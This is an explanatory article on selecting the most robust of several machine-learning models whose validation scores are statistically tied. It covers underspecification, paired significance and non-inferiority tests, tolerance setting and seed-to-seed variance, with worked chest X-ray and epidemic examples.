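# Choosing the most robust of several models with indistinguishable validation scores

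## The choice, and why average scores leave it open

Model selection is the step in machine learning where a team chooses which of several trained models to use. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets those numbers from examples. For a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, the examples are X-rays paired with labels, which are doctors' diagnoses. Training often produces several models whose average scores are nearly equal. Those models may still behave differently on X-rays from another hospital, and the team can't tell from the scores which will do better there.

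Standard practice is to split the labelled examples at random into three sets. Developers fit the model's weights on the training set and compare models and settings on the validation set, which the training algorithm does not use. They keep the test set out of both steps so that it can give a fair estimate of how the finished model will do on new cases of the same kind. The comparison usually relies on two averages, accuracy and loss. Accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right. Loss also reflects the model's confidence. A common version scores each case as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.51, though both may count as right answers. Both scores are means over all the cases in the set, so a rare kind of case has little effect on them.

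The models to choose from, here called candidates, can differ in network type or in training settings, such as step size. They can also come from repeated runs of one recipe with different seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so a new seed gives a new model. A single run can also supply several candidates if the team saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights taken at intervals during training. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical study of robustness, describes a set of different models with similarly low validation error as the typical outcome of the search.

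Validation scores measure performance on source data, which come from the conditions of training. Target data come from the conditions of use, and may differ in which inputs occur or in how inputs relate to labels. Either difference is called a distribution shift. A new X-ray machine, for example, changes the inputs. Freiesleben and Grote give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic in which the relation to the label changed. A dry cough and a lost sense of smell were clear signs of infection in 2020 but were much less common with the variants of 2022.

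### What "robust" can mean

Researchers use the word "robust" for several properties, and a model can have one without the others. Freiesleben and Grote argue that a claim of robustness must specify four things: what should stay stable, what may change, how far it may change, and how much movement in the stable quantity is acceptable. A quantity T is robust over a range of changes when d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every change m in the range, where Tₘ is the value of T after the change, d is the distance between the two values, and α is the largest acceptable distance. A hospital might require that accuracy fall by no more than three points on any of its four makes of X-ray machine.

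When selecting a model, a team may want even performance across groups of patients or clinics, accuracy that holds up under a particular distribution shift, or resistance to small input changes, whether accidental or deliberate. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) makes the usual distinction between adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate modifications that mislead a model, and non-adversarial robustness, which concerns such things as sensor noise, image compression, weather and drift over time.

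A good result on one kind of robustness is weak evidence about another. Adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, can make a model rely more on misleading features and so do worse on small subgroups. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studied when this happens, using synthetic data in which one feature always matched the label and a misleading one matched it only most of the time. The trade-off appeared in many cases but not all. When the misleading feature was only moderately reliable, training on attacks that capped the change to each input value made the classifier more robust to shift. When the misleading feature was highly reliable, this benefit remained only if the true feature was easy to learn. The analysis covers linear classifiers, so it is weak evidence of how often a large network would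 show either pattern. It does show that resistance to attack can't stand in for performance under shift, so a team has to decide which property it wants before choosing a model.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose the X-ray team has two candidate models, A and B. Most of the team's images come from a fixed machine, and a few come from a portable bedside machine.

| | Model A | Model B |
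|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on common cases (fixed machine) | 92% | 90% |
| Accuracy on rare cases (portable machine) | 70% | 86% |
| Average with 10% rare cases | 89.8% | 89.6% |
| Average with 50% rare cases | 81% | 88% |

If q is the share of rare cases, A's weighted average is 92 − 22q and B's is 90 − 4q, so the two are equal at q = 1/9, or about 11%. A validation set with 10% rare cases is close to that point. If it has 2,000 images, A gets 1,796 right and B gets 1,792, a margin that another draw of 2,000 images could easily reverse. A gets 36 more of the common cases right and B gets 32 more of the rare ones right, so these larger differences almost cancel in the average.

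The models are the same in the last two rows of the table, and only the mix of cases changes. *ProME* (2026), a paper on training for group robustness, describes this as subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of the groups change while the distribution within each group stays fixed. This is about the mildest kind of shift, since every kind of case was already in the source data, but it opens a gap of seven points.

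Which model is better depends on how it will be used. A hospital that will keep taking a tenth of its images at the bedside, and that considers all errors equally serious, would do almost equally well with either. A hospital about to open an intensive care ward should prefer B, because it will take more of its images at the bedside. B is also better by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subpopulation where a model does worst, which is 70% for A and 86% for B. Equal accuracy across groups is a poor criterion by itself, because a model that scored 75% on both kinds of image would meet it and still be worse than B on each.

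### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave the general condition behind this example its name. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance on source data. The journal version (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) defines the pipeline as the whole procedure for training and validating a model. Underspecification is therefore a property of the procedure and the data, and inspecting a single model won't reveal it. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes it as a gap between the requirements that builders have in mind and the ones that the pipeline enforces. Where the pipeline doesn't enforce a requirement, the seed, the order of the data or even the hardware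 may determine how the model behaves.

*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) traces the underlying idea to Leo Breiman, who in 2001 used the name "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many models that explain the same data about equally well. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates several layers of the effect: there may be many near-optimal models, they may give different answers on individual cases, and they may give the same answer based on different evidence. Differences of the last kind are the hardest to catch in validation. For example, two models can agree on every validation image even though one relies on the lungs and the other on a mark that the imaging machine leaves at the edge of the picture. They will disagree only on images without the mark.

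Variation between seeds also weakens claims that one method beats another. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that 86% of medical imaging classification papers had more than a 5% probability of claiming a false improvement. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to their calculation, which increases the evidence needed to claim an improvement.

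D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from another cause of failure, a structural conflict between source and target. In a structural conflict, every model that is best on the source data must rely on a feature that misleads in the target. Their example is surgical ink on photographs of skin lesions. Doctors mark the lesions that worry them, so the ink predicts cancer in the source data, and a model that ignores it is less accurate on that data.

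*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a paper on learning features that hold across environments, gives an example with exact numbers. The task is to classify a handwritten digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but the experimenters flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that classifies shapes perfectly can score only 75%. They then colour each image red or green. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, an average of 85%, but only 10% of the time at test. When colour and shape disagree in the training data, colour is right about 65% of the time, so the best strategy on that data is to follow colour and ignore shape. Ordinary training produced a model close to that strategy, with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. A network given only grey images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test.

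Choosing carefully among the top scorers would not have helped here, because the grey-image model was about 14 points behind and would never have counted as tied. A structural conflict requires different data, a different training method or accepting a large drop in accuracy on source data. With underspecification, a better model may be available with no loss of average accuracy, but it is hard to recognise. In practice the two problems can be hard to tell apart. If some tied candidates pass a test of the target behaviour and others fail, the pipeline is underspecified. If all of them fail, there may be a conflict, or the training method may favour the easier, misleading feature even though an equally accurate alternative exists.

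### An epidemic with two unknowns

D'Amour and colleagues introduce underspecification with a model that has only two parameters and no neural network. The SIR model of an epidemic divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed people, with shares s, i and r. Its equations are

ds/dt = −βis,  di/dt = βis − i/D,  dr/dt = i/D,

where β is the rate of transmission and D the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the middle equation reduces to di/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)i. Infections then grow as e^((β − 1/D)t). Early case counts reveal the growth rate β − 1/D and nothing more about the two parameters.

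The later course depends on a different combination, R₀ = βD, the number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. Infections peak when s has fallen to 1/R₀. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the share of the population infected at that moment as 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀. The table applies this formula to four pairs of parameters with the same growth rate of 0.14 a day, which doubles infections about every five days.

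| D (days) | β (per day) | β − 1/D | R₀ | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 1.7 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.4 | 22% |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 39% |

All four fit the early counts equally well, but their peaks differ almost fiftyfold. D'Amour and colleagues likewise obtained forecasts that were orders of magnitude apart. The ambiguity also arises with real diseases. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) showed that a growth rate of 1/28 a day is consistent with R₀ values of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, given infectious periods of 14, 28 and 42 days respectively.

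Richer or longer records may not remove the problem. In *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections*, Clum and Mixon (2020) considered counts of everyone infected so far, including those who had recovered. The resulting curve has three coefficients instead of one, but because the initial split between infected and recovered people is also unknown, the curve still determines only the growth rate. Perfect data would in principle determine both parameters, but noise makes them much harder to estimate. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated an outbreak with a true R₀ of 3 until more than half the population had been infected, then fitted it 1,000 times with fresh noise. The estimates of β and 1/D lay along a line on which their difference hardly changed, while R₀ ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. By the formula above, those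 extremes imply peaks of 13% and 48% of the population, against a true 30%.

According to *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023), the size and timing of the peak become clear once infections begin to saturate, which is late for anyone planning hospital beds. A different kind of information, such as a direct measurement of how long patients stay infectious, would fix D and make both clear sooner.

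The early counts correspond to a validation set, and the peak to performance in the target. A larger validation set from the same source estimates the same averages more precisely, much as more early counts improve the estimate of the growth rate. Measuring D corresponds to running a stress test, an evaluation designed to reveal behaviour that average held-out performance does not measure. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest such test that can decide between two candidates. The epidemic model is deliberately simple, but D'Amour and colleagues also found underspecification in trained networks for vision, medicine and language.

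### The order of the work

Before looking at the candidates' results, the team writes down which property it wants, for which groups or shifts, and the rule it will use to decide. It has to assume something about the target, because no rule based on source data alone picks the best model for every possible target. It also sets a tolerance, the amount of average accuracy it will give up for robustness.

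Next it finds the tied set, the candidates whose average scores differ by no more than the tolerance, compares only those on the property it named, and applies the rule. The X-ray team's rule might be to choose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy, with a tolerance of half a point. The average scores of A and B are 0.2 points apart, so both are in the tied set, and the team would choose B because its worst-group accuracy is 86%, compared with 70% for A.

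Freiesleben and Grote report that developers usually deploy the model with the lowest test error, which makes the test set part of the selection, so its score overstates the winner's performance. A locked test set avoids this because the team uses it only once, after the choice, to estimate the performance of B alone.

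## Deciding which candidates are tied

The X-ray team treated models A and B as tied because their scores were 0.2 points apart, within its tolerance of half a point. But scores on 2,000 images carry sampling error, which may hide a real difference of more than half a point or make equally good models look different. Before calling candidates tied, the team needs to know how far the observed difference could be from the one it would find with unlimited images from the same source.

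### Comparing two models on the same images

Suppose the team draws a different 2,000 images. This time A gets 1,822 right (91.1%) and B gets 1,806 (90.3%), a lead of 0.8 points for A. Because the team tested both models on the same images, it can count how many both got right and how many only one got right.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,746 | 76 |
| A wrong | 60 | 118 |

The 1,864 images on which both are right or both are wrong contribute nothing to the difference. Score each image +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. Call the two counts b = 76 and c = 60, and the number of images n. The mean score is d = (b − c)/n = 0.008, which is A's lead. Every score other than zero has a square of 1, so the mean square is (b + c)/n, and the variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean. The standard error of d, a measure of its typical sampling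 error, is therefore

SE = √{[(b + c)/n − d²]/n} = √{[0.068 − 0.000064]/2,000} ≈ 0.0058,

or 0.58 points. Someone who treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of images would add their variances and get √[(0.911 × 0.089 + 0.903 × 0.097)/2,000], or 0.92 points. That figure is too large because some images are hard for both models. A draw with many hard images lowers both scores together and leaves the difference much as it was.

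*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) considers language models with about 50% accuracy whose compressed versions change from right to wrong, or the reverse, on about 10% of questions. Ignoring the fact that both versions answer the same questions overstates the standard error of the accuracy difference by a factor of about 2.2. Using a paired test, the paper attributes a drop of 0.79% in one compressed model to real damage, with a p-value of about 0.00002.

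The test they adapted is McNemar's, from 1947. If two models are equally accurate, an image that only one gets right is as likely to favour either, like a coin toss. McNemar's statistic measures how uneven the split is:

(b − c)²/(b + c) = 16²/136 ≈ 1.88.

For equally accurate models, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. A value of 1.88 gives a p-value of 0.17, meaning that equally accurate models would produce a split at least this uneven about 17% of the time. The team can also calculate an exact p-value by treating each case that only one model gets right as a fair coin toss, which gives about 0.20. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found the exact version too cautious and preferred either the approximation or a "mid-p" version, which counts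 only half the probability of the observed split. Here the mid-p value is also 0.17.

All these formulas assume independent examples. Ten X-rays of one patient are not independent, so a team with such data should treat the patient as the unit of analysis, for instance by resampling patients instead of images.

### Failing to find a difference

A p-value of 0.17 does not show that A and B are equal. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead is 0.8 ± 1.14 points, so B could be 0.3 points better than A or 1.9 points worse. If every nonsignificant difference counted as a tie, almost any two models would tie on a small enough validation set, which would reward the team for collecting less data.

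Detecting a true gap of 0.8 points 80% of the time, using a test at the 5% level and assuming the same rate of disagreement, would take about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.068/0.008² ≈ 8,300 images. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against a common shortcut for this calculation, which takes the sample size for two separate groups and adjusts it for correlation. When the accuracies are close, the shortcut gives only about half the number needed. Close comparisons are common. On MMLU-Pro, a test for language models, every gap between neighbours in the top ten was under 7 points.

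To show that B is good enough, the team needs a non-inferiority test. It starts from the assumption that B is worse than A by at least the tolerance t, and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong enough. With a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a model that is worse by exactly t, B passes if

d + 1.645 × SE < t.

The left side is 0.8 + 0.96 = 1.76 points. The last column of the table gives the number of images needed for an 80% chance of passing when the models are truly equal and disagree on 6.8% of images. The formula is n ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.068/t².

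| Tolerance | Does B pass with these 2,000 images? | Images needed if A and B are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | No | about 16,800 |
| 1 point | No | about 4,200 |
| 2 points | Yes | about 1,050 |

So 2,000 images can't establish a tie to within half a point for these two models. The team can label more images, accept a wider tolerance, or keep using observed scores and acknowledge that the tie is provisional. Establishing a tie takes fewer images when the candidates disagree less often. At a disagreement rate of 2%, which might describe two checkpoints from late in one run, a half-point tolerance takes about 4,900 images.

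An equivalence test applies the same idea in both directions, checking whether either model is better by more than a margin. Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, used one to compare two network architectures on 4,000 images from inside the digestive tract. The cross-validated accuracies were 92.12% and 91.70%, with a 90% confidence interval for the difference of −0.33 to +1.18 points, well inside the margin of 3 points. A reader who considers 3 points too generous could use any margin above 1.18 and still find the models equivalent. Non-inferiority is usually enough when selecting a model, since a team looking for robustness won't object if the more robust candidate is also more accurate.

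### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance is a judgement about trade-offs, so a team can't derive it from statistics. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) note in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* that earlier work typically used ad hoc thresholds, such as a fixed 1% of loss. A team can set a better tolerance by comparing what it gives up if conditions stay the same with what it gains if they change.

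Let π be the probability that conditions change and G the accuracy the robust model would then gain over its rival. Giving up t points in unchanged conditions breaks even when (1 − π)t = πG, so the largest sensible tolerance is

t = πG/(1 − π).

In the earlier example, B was 7 points better than A once half the images came from the portable machine. If the hospital puts the chance of that shift at 10%, the formula gives 0.1 × 7/0.9, or about 0.8 points, so a half-point tolerance is reasonable. At 5%, it gives less than 0.4 points, so half a point is too much. The hospital has to guess this probability, but writing it down lets colleagues dispute it.

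This arithmetic counts all errors alike, which is rarely right in medicine. Suppose the hospital reads 20,000 images a year and considers a missed pneumonia as bad as ten false alarms. Half a point of accuracy is then 100 extra errors a year, which could do as much harm as 100 false alarms or as much as 1,000, depending on how many are missed pneumonias. The team should set the tolerance in harm per image, counting a false alarm as 1 and a missed pneumonia as 10. The paired method still works, with the standard error now equal to the standard deviation of the per-image differences in harm between the two models, divided by √n.

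Another option is to set a separate tolerance for each metric. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) uses a definition that places two models in the same Rashomon set only if they are close enough on every chosen metric. A hospital might allow a difference of half a percentage point in overall accuracy but only a fifth of a point in the share of pneumonias detected. Fixing these tolerances in advance keeps the team from choosing values that include its favourite model.

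### Accuracy or loss

Two candidates can be tied on accuracy and far apart on loss, or the reverse. For example, two checkpoints from one run might be scored on 100 images with the loss −ln p.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Images right | 90, each with p = 0.80 | 92, each with p = 0.95 |
| Images wrong | 10, each with p = 0.30 | 8, each with p = 0.01 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 92% |
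| Mean loss | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The later checkpoint makes fewer mistakes but is much more confident in the ones it makes. Each of its eight errors adds 4.6 to the total loss, compared with 1.2 for each error by the earlier checkpoint. A few very confident errors can therefore raise the loss while accuracy stays the same or improves.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, measured how much this matters when choosing a checkpoint. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger one, ResNet-50, on two sets of photographs. For each run, they calculated how far the chosen checkpoint's test accuracy fell short of the run's best test accuracy, as a fraction of that best. The table gives the 95th percentile of this shortfall, so it describes bad cases rather than typical ones. All four rows are for networks trained with the ordinary −ln p loss. Early stopping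 here means ending the run after 20 passes through the data without an improvement in the score.

| | Chosen by validation loss | Chosen by validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, full run | 18.3% | 1.8% |
| Tabular data, full run | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Photographs, early stopping | 18.3% | 3.0% |
| Tabular data, early stopping | 17.1% | 19.8% |

When all the checkpoints were available, choosing by accuracy gave more accurate models. On tabular data, this advantage disappeared when accuracy also decided when to stop training, probably because accuracy changes in steps and can stay flat while the model is still improving, so training ends too soon. No criterion was best in every setting. Apicella and colleagues trained the photograph models from scratch, without the usual random alterations to the images, and included no language models, so the size of the gap on photographs may not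 carry over to other ways of training.

If computing time allows, a team can finish the run, save the checkpoints and rank them by the measure it cares about. Loss is better when doctors will act on the stated probabilities, because it penalises the later checkpoint's confident errors. If the doctors will see only a yes or no, accuracy or cost per image is more relevant.

### Many candidates at once

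Fifty candidates make 1,225 pairs. If all fifty were equally accurate, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 61 false differences on average. Two older methods consider all the candidates together instead.

The one-standard-error rule selects the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best. Statisticians proposed it for choosing the size of a decision tree, and the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, still describes it as a common approach. The scores normally come from cross-validation, which divides the data into K parts and trains each model K times, leaving out a different part each time for testing. The standard error is the standard deviation of the K test scores divided by √K.

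That formula assumes that the K errors are nearly independent, but the training sets overlap heavily. *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) proves that the formula is sound in large samples if the fitted model approaches the truth quickly enough. In simulations with linear models, however, the formula's estimate was 50 to 100% too high or too low in various settings. The rule was usually better than choosing the model with the lowest error for finding which variables mattered, but often worse for prediction.

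The rule is also poorly suited to choosing among seeds. Fifty runs of one recipe are equally simple, so a team would have to choose the most robust run instead of the simplest. One standard error is also a narrow band. A's accuracy has a standard error of 0.64 points, so the rule would exclude B, which is 0.8 points behind, even though the paired test found no clear difference between them.

*The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) presents a method with a stated error rate. The method starts with all the candidates and tests whether they have equal expected loss. If the test rejects equality, the method removes the worst candidate and tests the rest again. Once the test fails to reject, the remaining candidates form the model confidence set. In large samples, a 95% set contains the best model, or all of the best if several are equal, with probability at least 95%. Repeated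 testing does not increase the error rate, because a best model can be removed only after all the worse ones are gone, when the test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting equality.

One version of the test takes the difference between each candidate's mean loss and the average over those still in the set, then divides it by its standard error. The largest of these ratios is the test statistic, and the candidate that produced it is the one to remove. Resampling the data many times shows how large the statistic would get if all the candidates were equally good. The removal rule has to be consistent with the test statistic. Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014) reported that, because of a programming error, some of their simulations had combined this rule with a statistic that didn't match it.

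Each candidate also gets a p-value, the largest from any test up to its removal. If the first five tests gave p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.07, the third candidate's would be 0.04, and a 95% set would drop the first four candidates and keep the fifth.

The method assumes that the differences in loss between candidates have a stable average across the data, that extreme differences are not too common, and that any dependence between observations fades with distance. It also assumes that no two candidates' losses differ by the same amount on every example, which rules out duplicate checkpoints. Independent images meet most of these conditions. However, if the loss is −ln p, a model that gives a true label zero probability has infinite loss, so a team using this loss should cap it.

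When the data are uninformative, the set is large and includes inferior models. Hansen and colleagues consider this a strength, and their application to inflation forecasts illustrates it. Few models survived in a period of volatile inflation, which provided a lot of information for the test, while the calmer period that followed held little information about which forecasts were best. But this means that belonging to the set doesn't show that a model is good enough. Conversely, with a huge validation set, the method can discard a candidate that is only 0.1 points behind and well within the tolerance.

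The tolerance is therefore the better definition of a tie for choosing a robust model, where the data can support it. The confidence set is useful for checking how few candidates a small validation set has ruled out. Testing 49 candidates against a leader also requires a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5% by 49 replaces 1.645 standard errors with about 3.1, which adds 1.8 points to the observed gap for models like A and B.

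### Fifty seeds on medical images

Lockfisch and colleagues examined ties of this kind by training 1,500 models. They trained 50 for each combination of four network architectures and five kinds of medical image (abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays), and 500 more to study the effect of network size. Every network began with weights from earlier training on everyday photographs, except for a new last layer with random starting weights. Within a combination, the models differed only in those random starting weights.

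To decide which models were tied, they calculated an exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate of the most accurate of the 50. They counted another model as distinguishable only if its interval lay entirely above the best model's. By this criterion, all but two of the 1,000 models in the main experiments were indistinguishable from the best model in their combination.

The result depends partly on small datasets. The best ResNet50 model got 4 of the 78 breast ultrasound validation images wrong, and another model counted as worse only if it got at least 17 wrong. For retinal scans, with 10,832 validation images, the threshold was only 0.6 percentage points above the best error rate. Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also conservative. For two models like A and B on 2,000 images, separate intervals stop overlapping at a gap of about 2.5 points, whereas the paired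 test detects a gap of about 1.1 points.

The paper's own paired tests separated many more models. For abdominal CT scans with the ConvNeXt architecture, only 16% of the other models were indistinguishable from the best on the validation set, and 12% on the test set. These tests probably find a few too many differences, because the reference model was picked for its high score, which is therefore somewhat inflated. "All but two" overstates how closely tied the models were, but the evidence that more than one was tied is solid, since every combination had models that the paired test could not separate from the best.

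Validation scores were also a poor guide to test scores, since models that did well on one set often did worse on the other. Lockfisch and colleagues don't give a correlation coefficient, so the strength of this pattern is unclear. Noise would produce it among closely matched models, but for some datasets the validation and test sets also seem to differ in difficulty. On retinal scans, for example, the best ResNet50 error was 2.0% in validation and 9.1% in the test.

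The share of test cases on which the 50 tied models did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for blood cells with ConvNeXt, to 50%, for breast ultrasounds with EfficientNetB2. A single differing model is enough to count a case, so two models drawn at random disagreed much less often, on about 0.4% of the blood cell images and 11% of the ultrasounds. A hospital that deploys a single ultrasound model would still have received a different answer from another seed for about one image in nine. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest combining several models and referring a case to a doctor when they disagree.

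## Whether tied models really differ

Experiments on ordinary test data find almost no real differences between seeds of a well-tuned recipe, so luck could explain why validation scores were a poor guide to test scores for the medical models that Lockfisch and colleagues trained. Stress tests, however, have exposed large differences between models of the same kind. A team could deploy any of the tied models if they differed only by luck, but these results suggest that choosing carefully is worth the effort when the models will face conditions like those in the stress tests.

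### Lucky seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network with 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a gap that computer vision researchers widely considered significant. In a smaller experiment with longer training, the spread did not narrow after accuracy had levelled off. Picard concluded that some seeds are "intrinsically better", but luck would produce the same results. All the runs were tested on the same images, and chance differences in which ones a run gets right need not disappear with more training. Chance would also produce a range this wide, since 10,000 draws from a bell curve with Picard's standard deviation of 0.23 points would span about 1.8 points.

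Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested whether random seeds that score well on some test images also score well on others. The experiment used a similar network on the same photographs, with 60,000 runs at each of four lengths of training. After the longest, 64 passes through the data, average accuracy was 94.42% and some seeds got above 95%. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and picked the quarter of runs that scored highest on one half. Given the spread of the scores, those runs would have beaten the average on that half by roughly 0.26 percentage points. On the other half, they beat it by 0.02. The run that scored best on the first half did not beat the average on the second.

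### Measuring the real differences

A run's true accuracy is its accuracy on unlimited images of the same kind. Jordan estimates how much this varies between runs by subtracting the spread that chance would produce from the spread in test scores.

For each of the n test images, let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. Suppose that a run's error on one image gives no clue to its errors on the others. Its errors are then like n separate tosses of biased coins, and the variance of the error rate between runs is

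V_luck = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

A model that is really better gets more images right across the whole set, so its successes tend to come together. This makes the observed variance larger than V_luck, and the estimate of the real variance is

V_true = [n/(n − 1)] × (V_observed − V_luck).

The subtraction leaves the sum of the covariances between errors on different images, divided by n². There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different images, so multiplying by n/(n − 1) gives the average covariance. Jordan proves that this is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy. The table gives the square roots of the three quantities, in percentage points, for two training lengths.

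| Passes through the data | Observed standard deviation | Expected from luck | Estimated true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.033 |

Real differences between runs accounted for most of the spread after four training passes, but only about 5% of the variance after 64, when errors on different images were very close to independent. For example, 36.2% of the fully trained runs classified one particular image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If errors were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 22.0% of runs would get both right, and 21.8% did. Among the nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by two percentage points or more.

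The estimator often subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so it can need very many runs. With 50 runs, the observed variance is uncertain by about 20%, which would hide real differences as small as those after 64 passes. The estimate may even be negative, which a team should read as no detectable difference. Fifty runs are enough when the observed spread is several times what chance alone would produce.

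### How much luck to expect

For tasks with two classes, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, Jordan derived a simpler formula for the variance from luck:

V_luck ≈ error/(2n).

The formula relies on a regularity that Jiang and colleagues reported in 2021. Among images that 30% of runs call positive, about 30% are positive, and the same holds for other percentages. If a share q of runs call an image positive, the chance that it is positive is also q, so a run picked at random is wrong with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). The variance between runs on that image is q(1 − q), which is half as much. The average variance per image is therefore half the error rate, and dividing by n gives the variance of the whole score. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, one for each way of sorting the ten kinds of photograph into two groups, and its predictions closely matched the observed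 spread (R² = 0.996).

For an X-ray model with 10% error on 2,000 images, the formula gives a standard deviation of √(0.10/4,000), or 0.5 points. The scores of fifty equally good seeds would typically span about 2.2 points, with the highest 1.1 points above the average. A team that saw this range might easily believe it had found a better model.

The ordinary standard error of one model's accuracy is a poor substitute for this figure because it measures how much a score would change with a new set of images. Here it would be √(0.10 × 0.90/2,000), or 0.67 points. Scores from different seeds on the same images vary less. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary formula overstated the variance between runs by a factor of about 2.5, so a team that relied on it could dismiss real differences as luck.

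Jordan's results also suggest that some of the spread between seeds on small medical datasets is luck, whose effect shrinks as test cases are added. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* collected standard deviations between seeds of 0.2 to 2.4 points, from studies with 16 to 188 test cases. For a two-class model with 15% error on 100 cases, luck alone would give a standard deviation in accuracy of 2.7 points, though the comparison is rough because the studies measured other scores. The paper simulates a spread of 1 point regardless of test set size, and concludes that a method needs a lead of more than 3 points to be convincing. It acknowledges that this may overstate the problem for large test sets, but expects variation within subgroups to remain.

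### Recipes that give unequal models

Some training recipes do produce models that differ in quality on ordinary data. Jordan took two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018, and fine-tuned each (trained it further on a new task) in 1,000 separate runs to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Observed standard deviation on the test set | 0.80 points | 2.24 points |
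| Estimated true standard deviation | 0.21 points | 2.08 points |

With BERT-base, the 15% of seeds that did best in validation beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points. BERT-large was unstable. Its accuracy varied by more than 15 points, and about 86% of the variance reflected real differences between runs. Rerunning BERT-large and keeping the best run was therefore a sensible strategy, as other researchers had found in 2020.

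Poor tuning can have a similar effect. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the random starting weights as well as the seed. When they trained with a small step size, average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest, even though all the networks fitted the training images almost perfectly. A standard, well-tuned training recipe removed the difference. Gaps this large would be obvious in validation, so they wouldn't affect the choice between tied models.

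Real differences between seeds also occur in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) found that agents trained with different seeds really did differ in final success, so evaluating them more often would not reduce the variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs of a fine-tuned language model was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote, which would be hard to attribute to luck alone.

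### Differences that appear under shift

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports much larger differences between models with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test images. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, changing only the seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a model's accuracy on them was not clearly related to its ordinary accuracy.

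Jordan's formula for V_luck rules out luck as the main cause. The variance from luck is largest when half the runs get each image wrong, so it can't exceed 1/(4n) for n images. With 50,000 images, the standard deviation from luck is at most 0.22 points, less than a tenth of the spread on pixelated images.

D'Amour and colleagues also used a permutation test, which shuffles results at random to estimate how large the differences would be by chance. The differences between the models were consistent with chance on ImageNet but not on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

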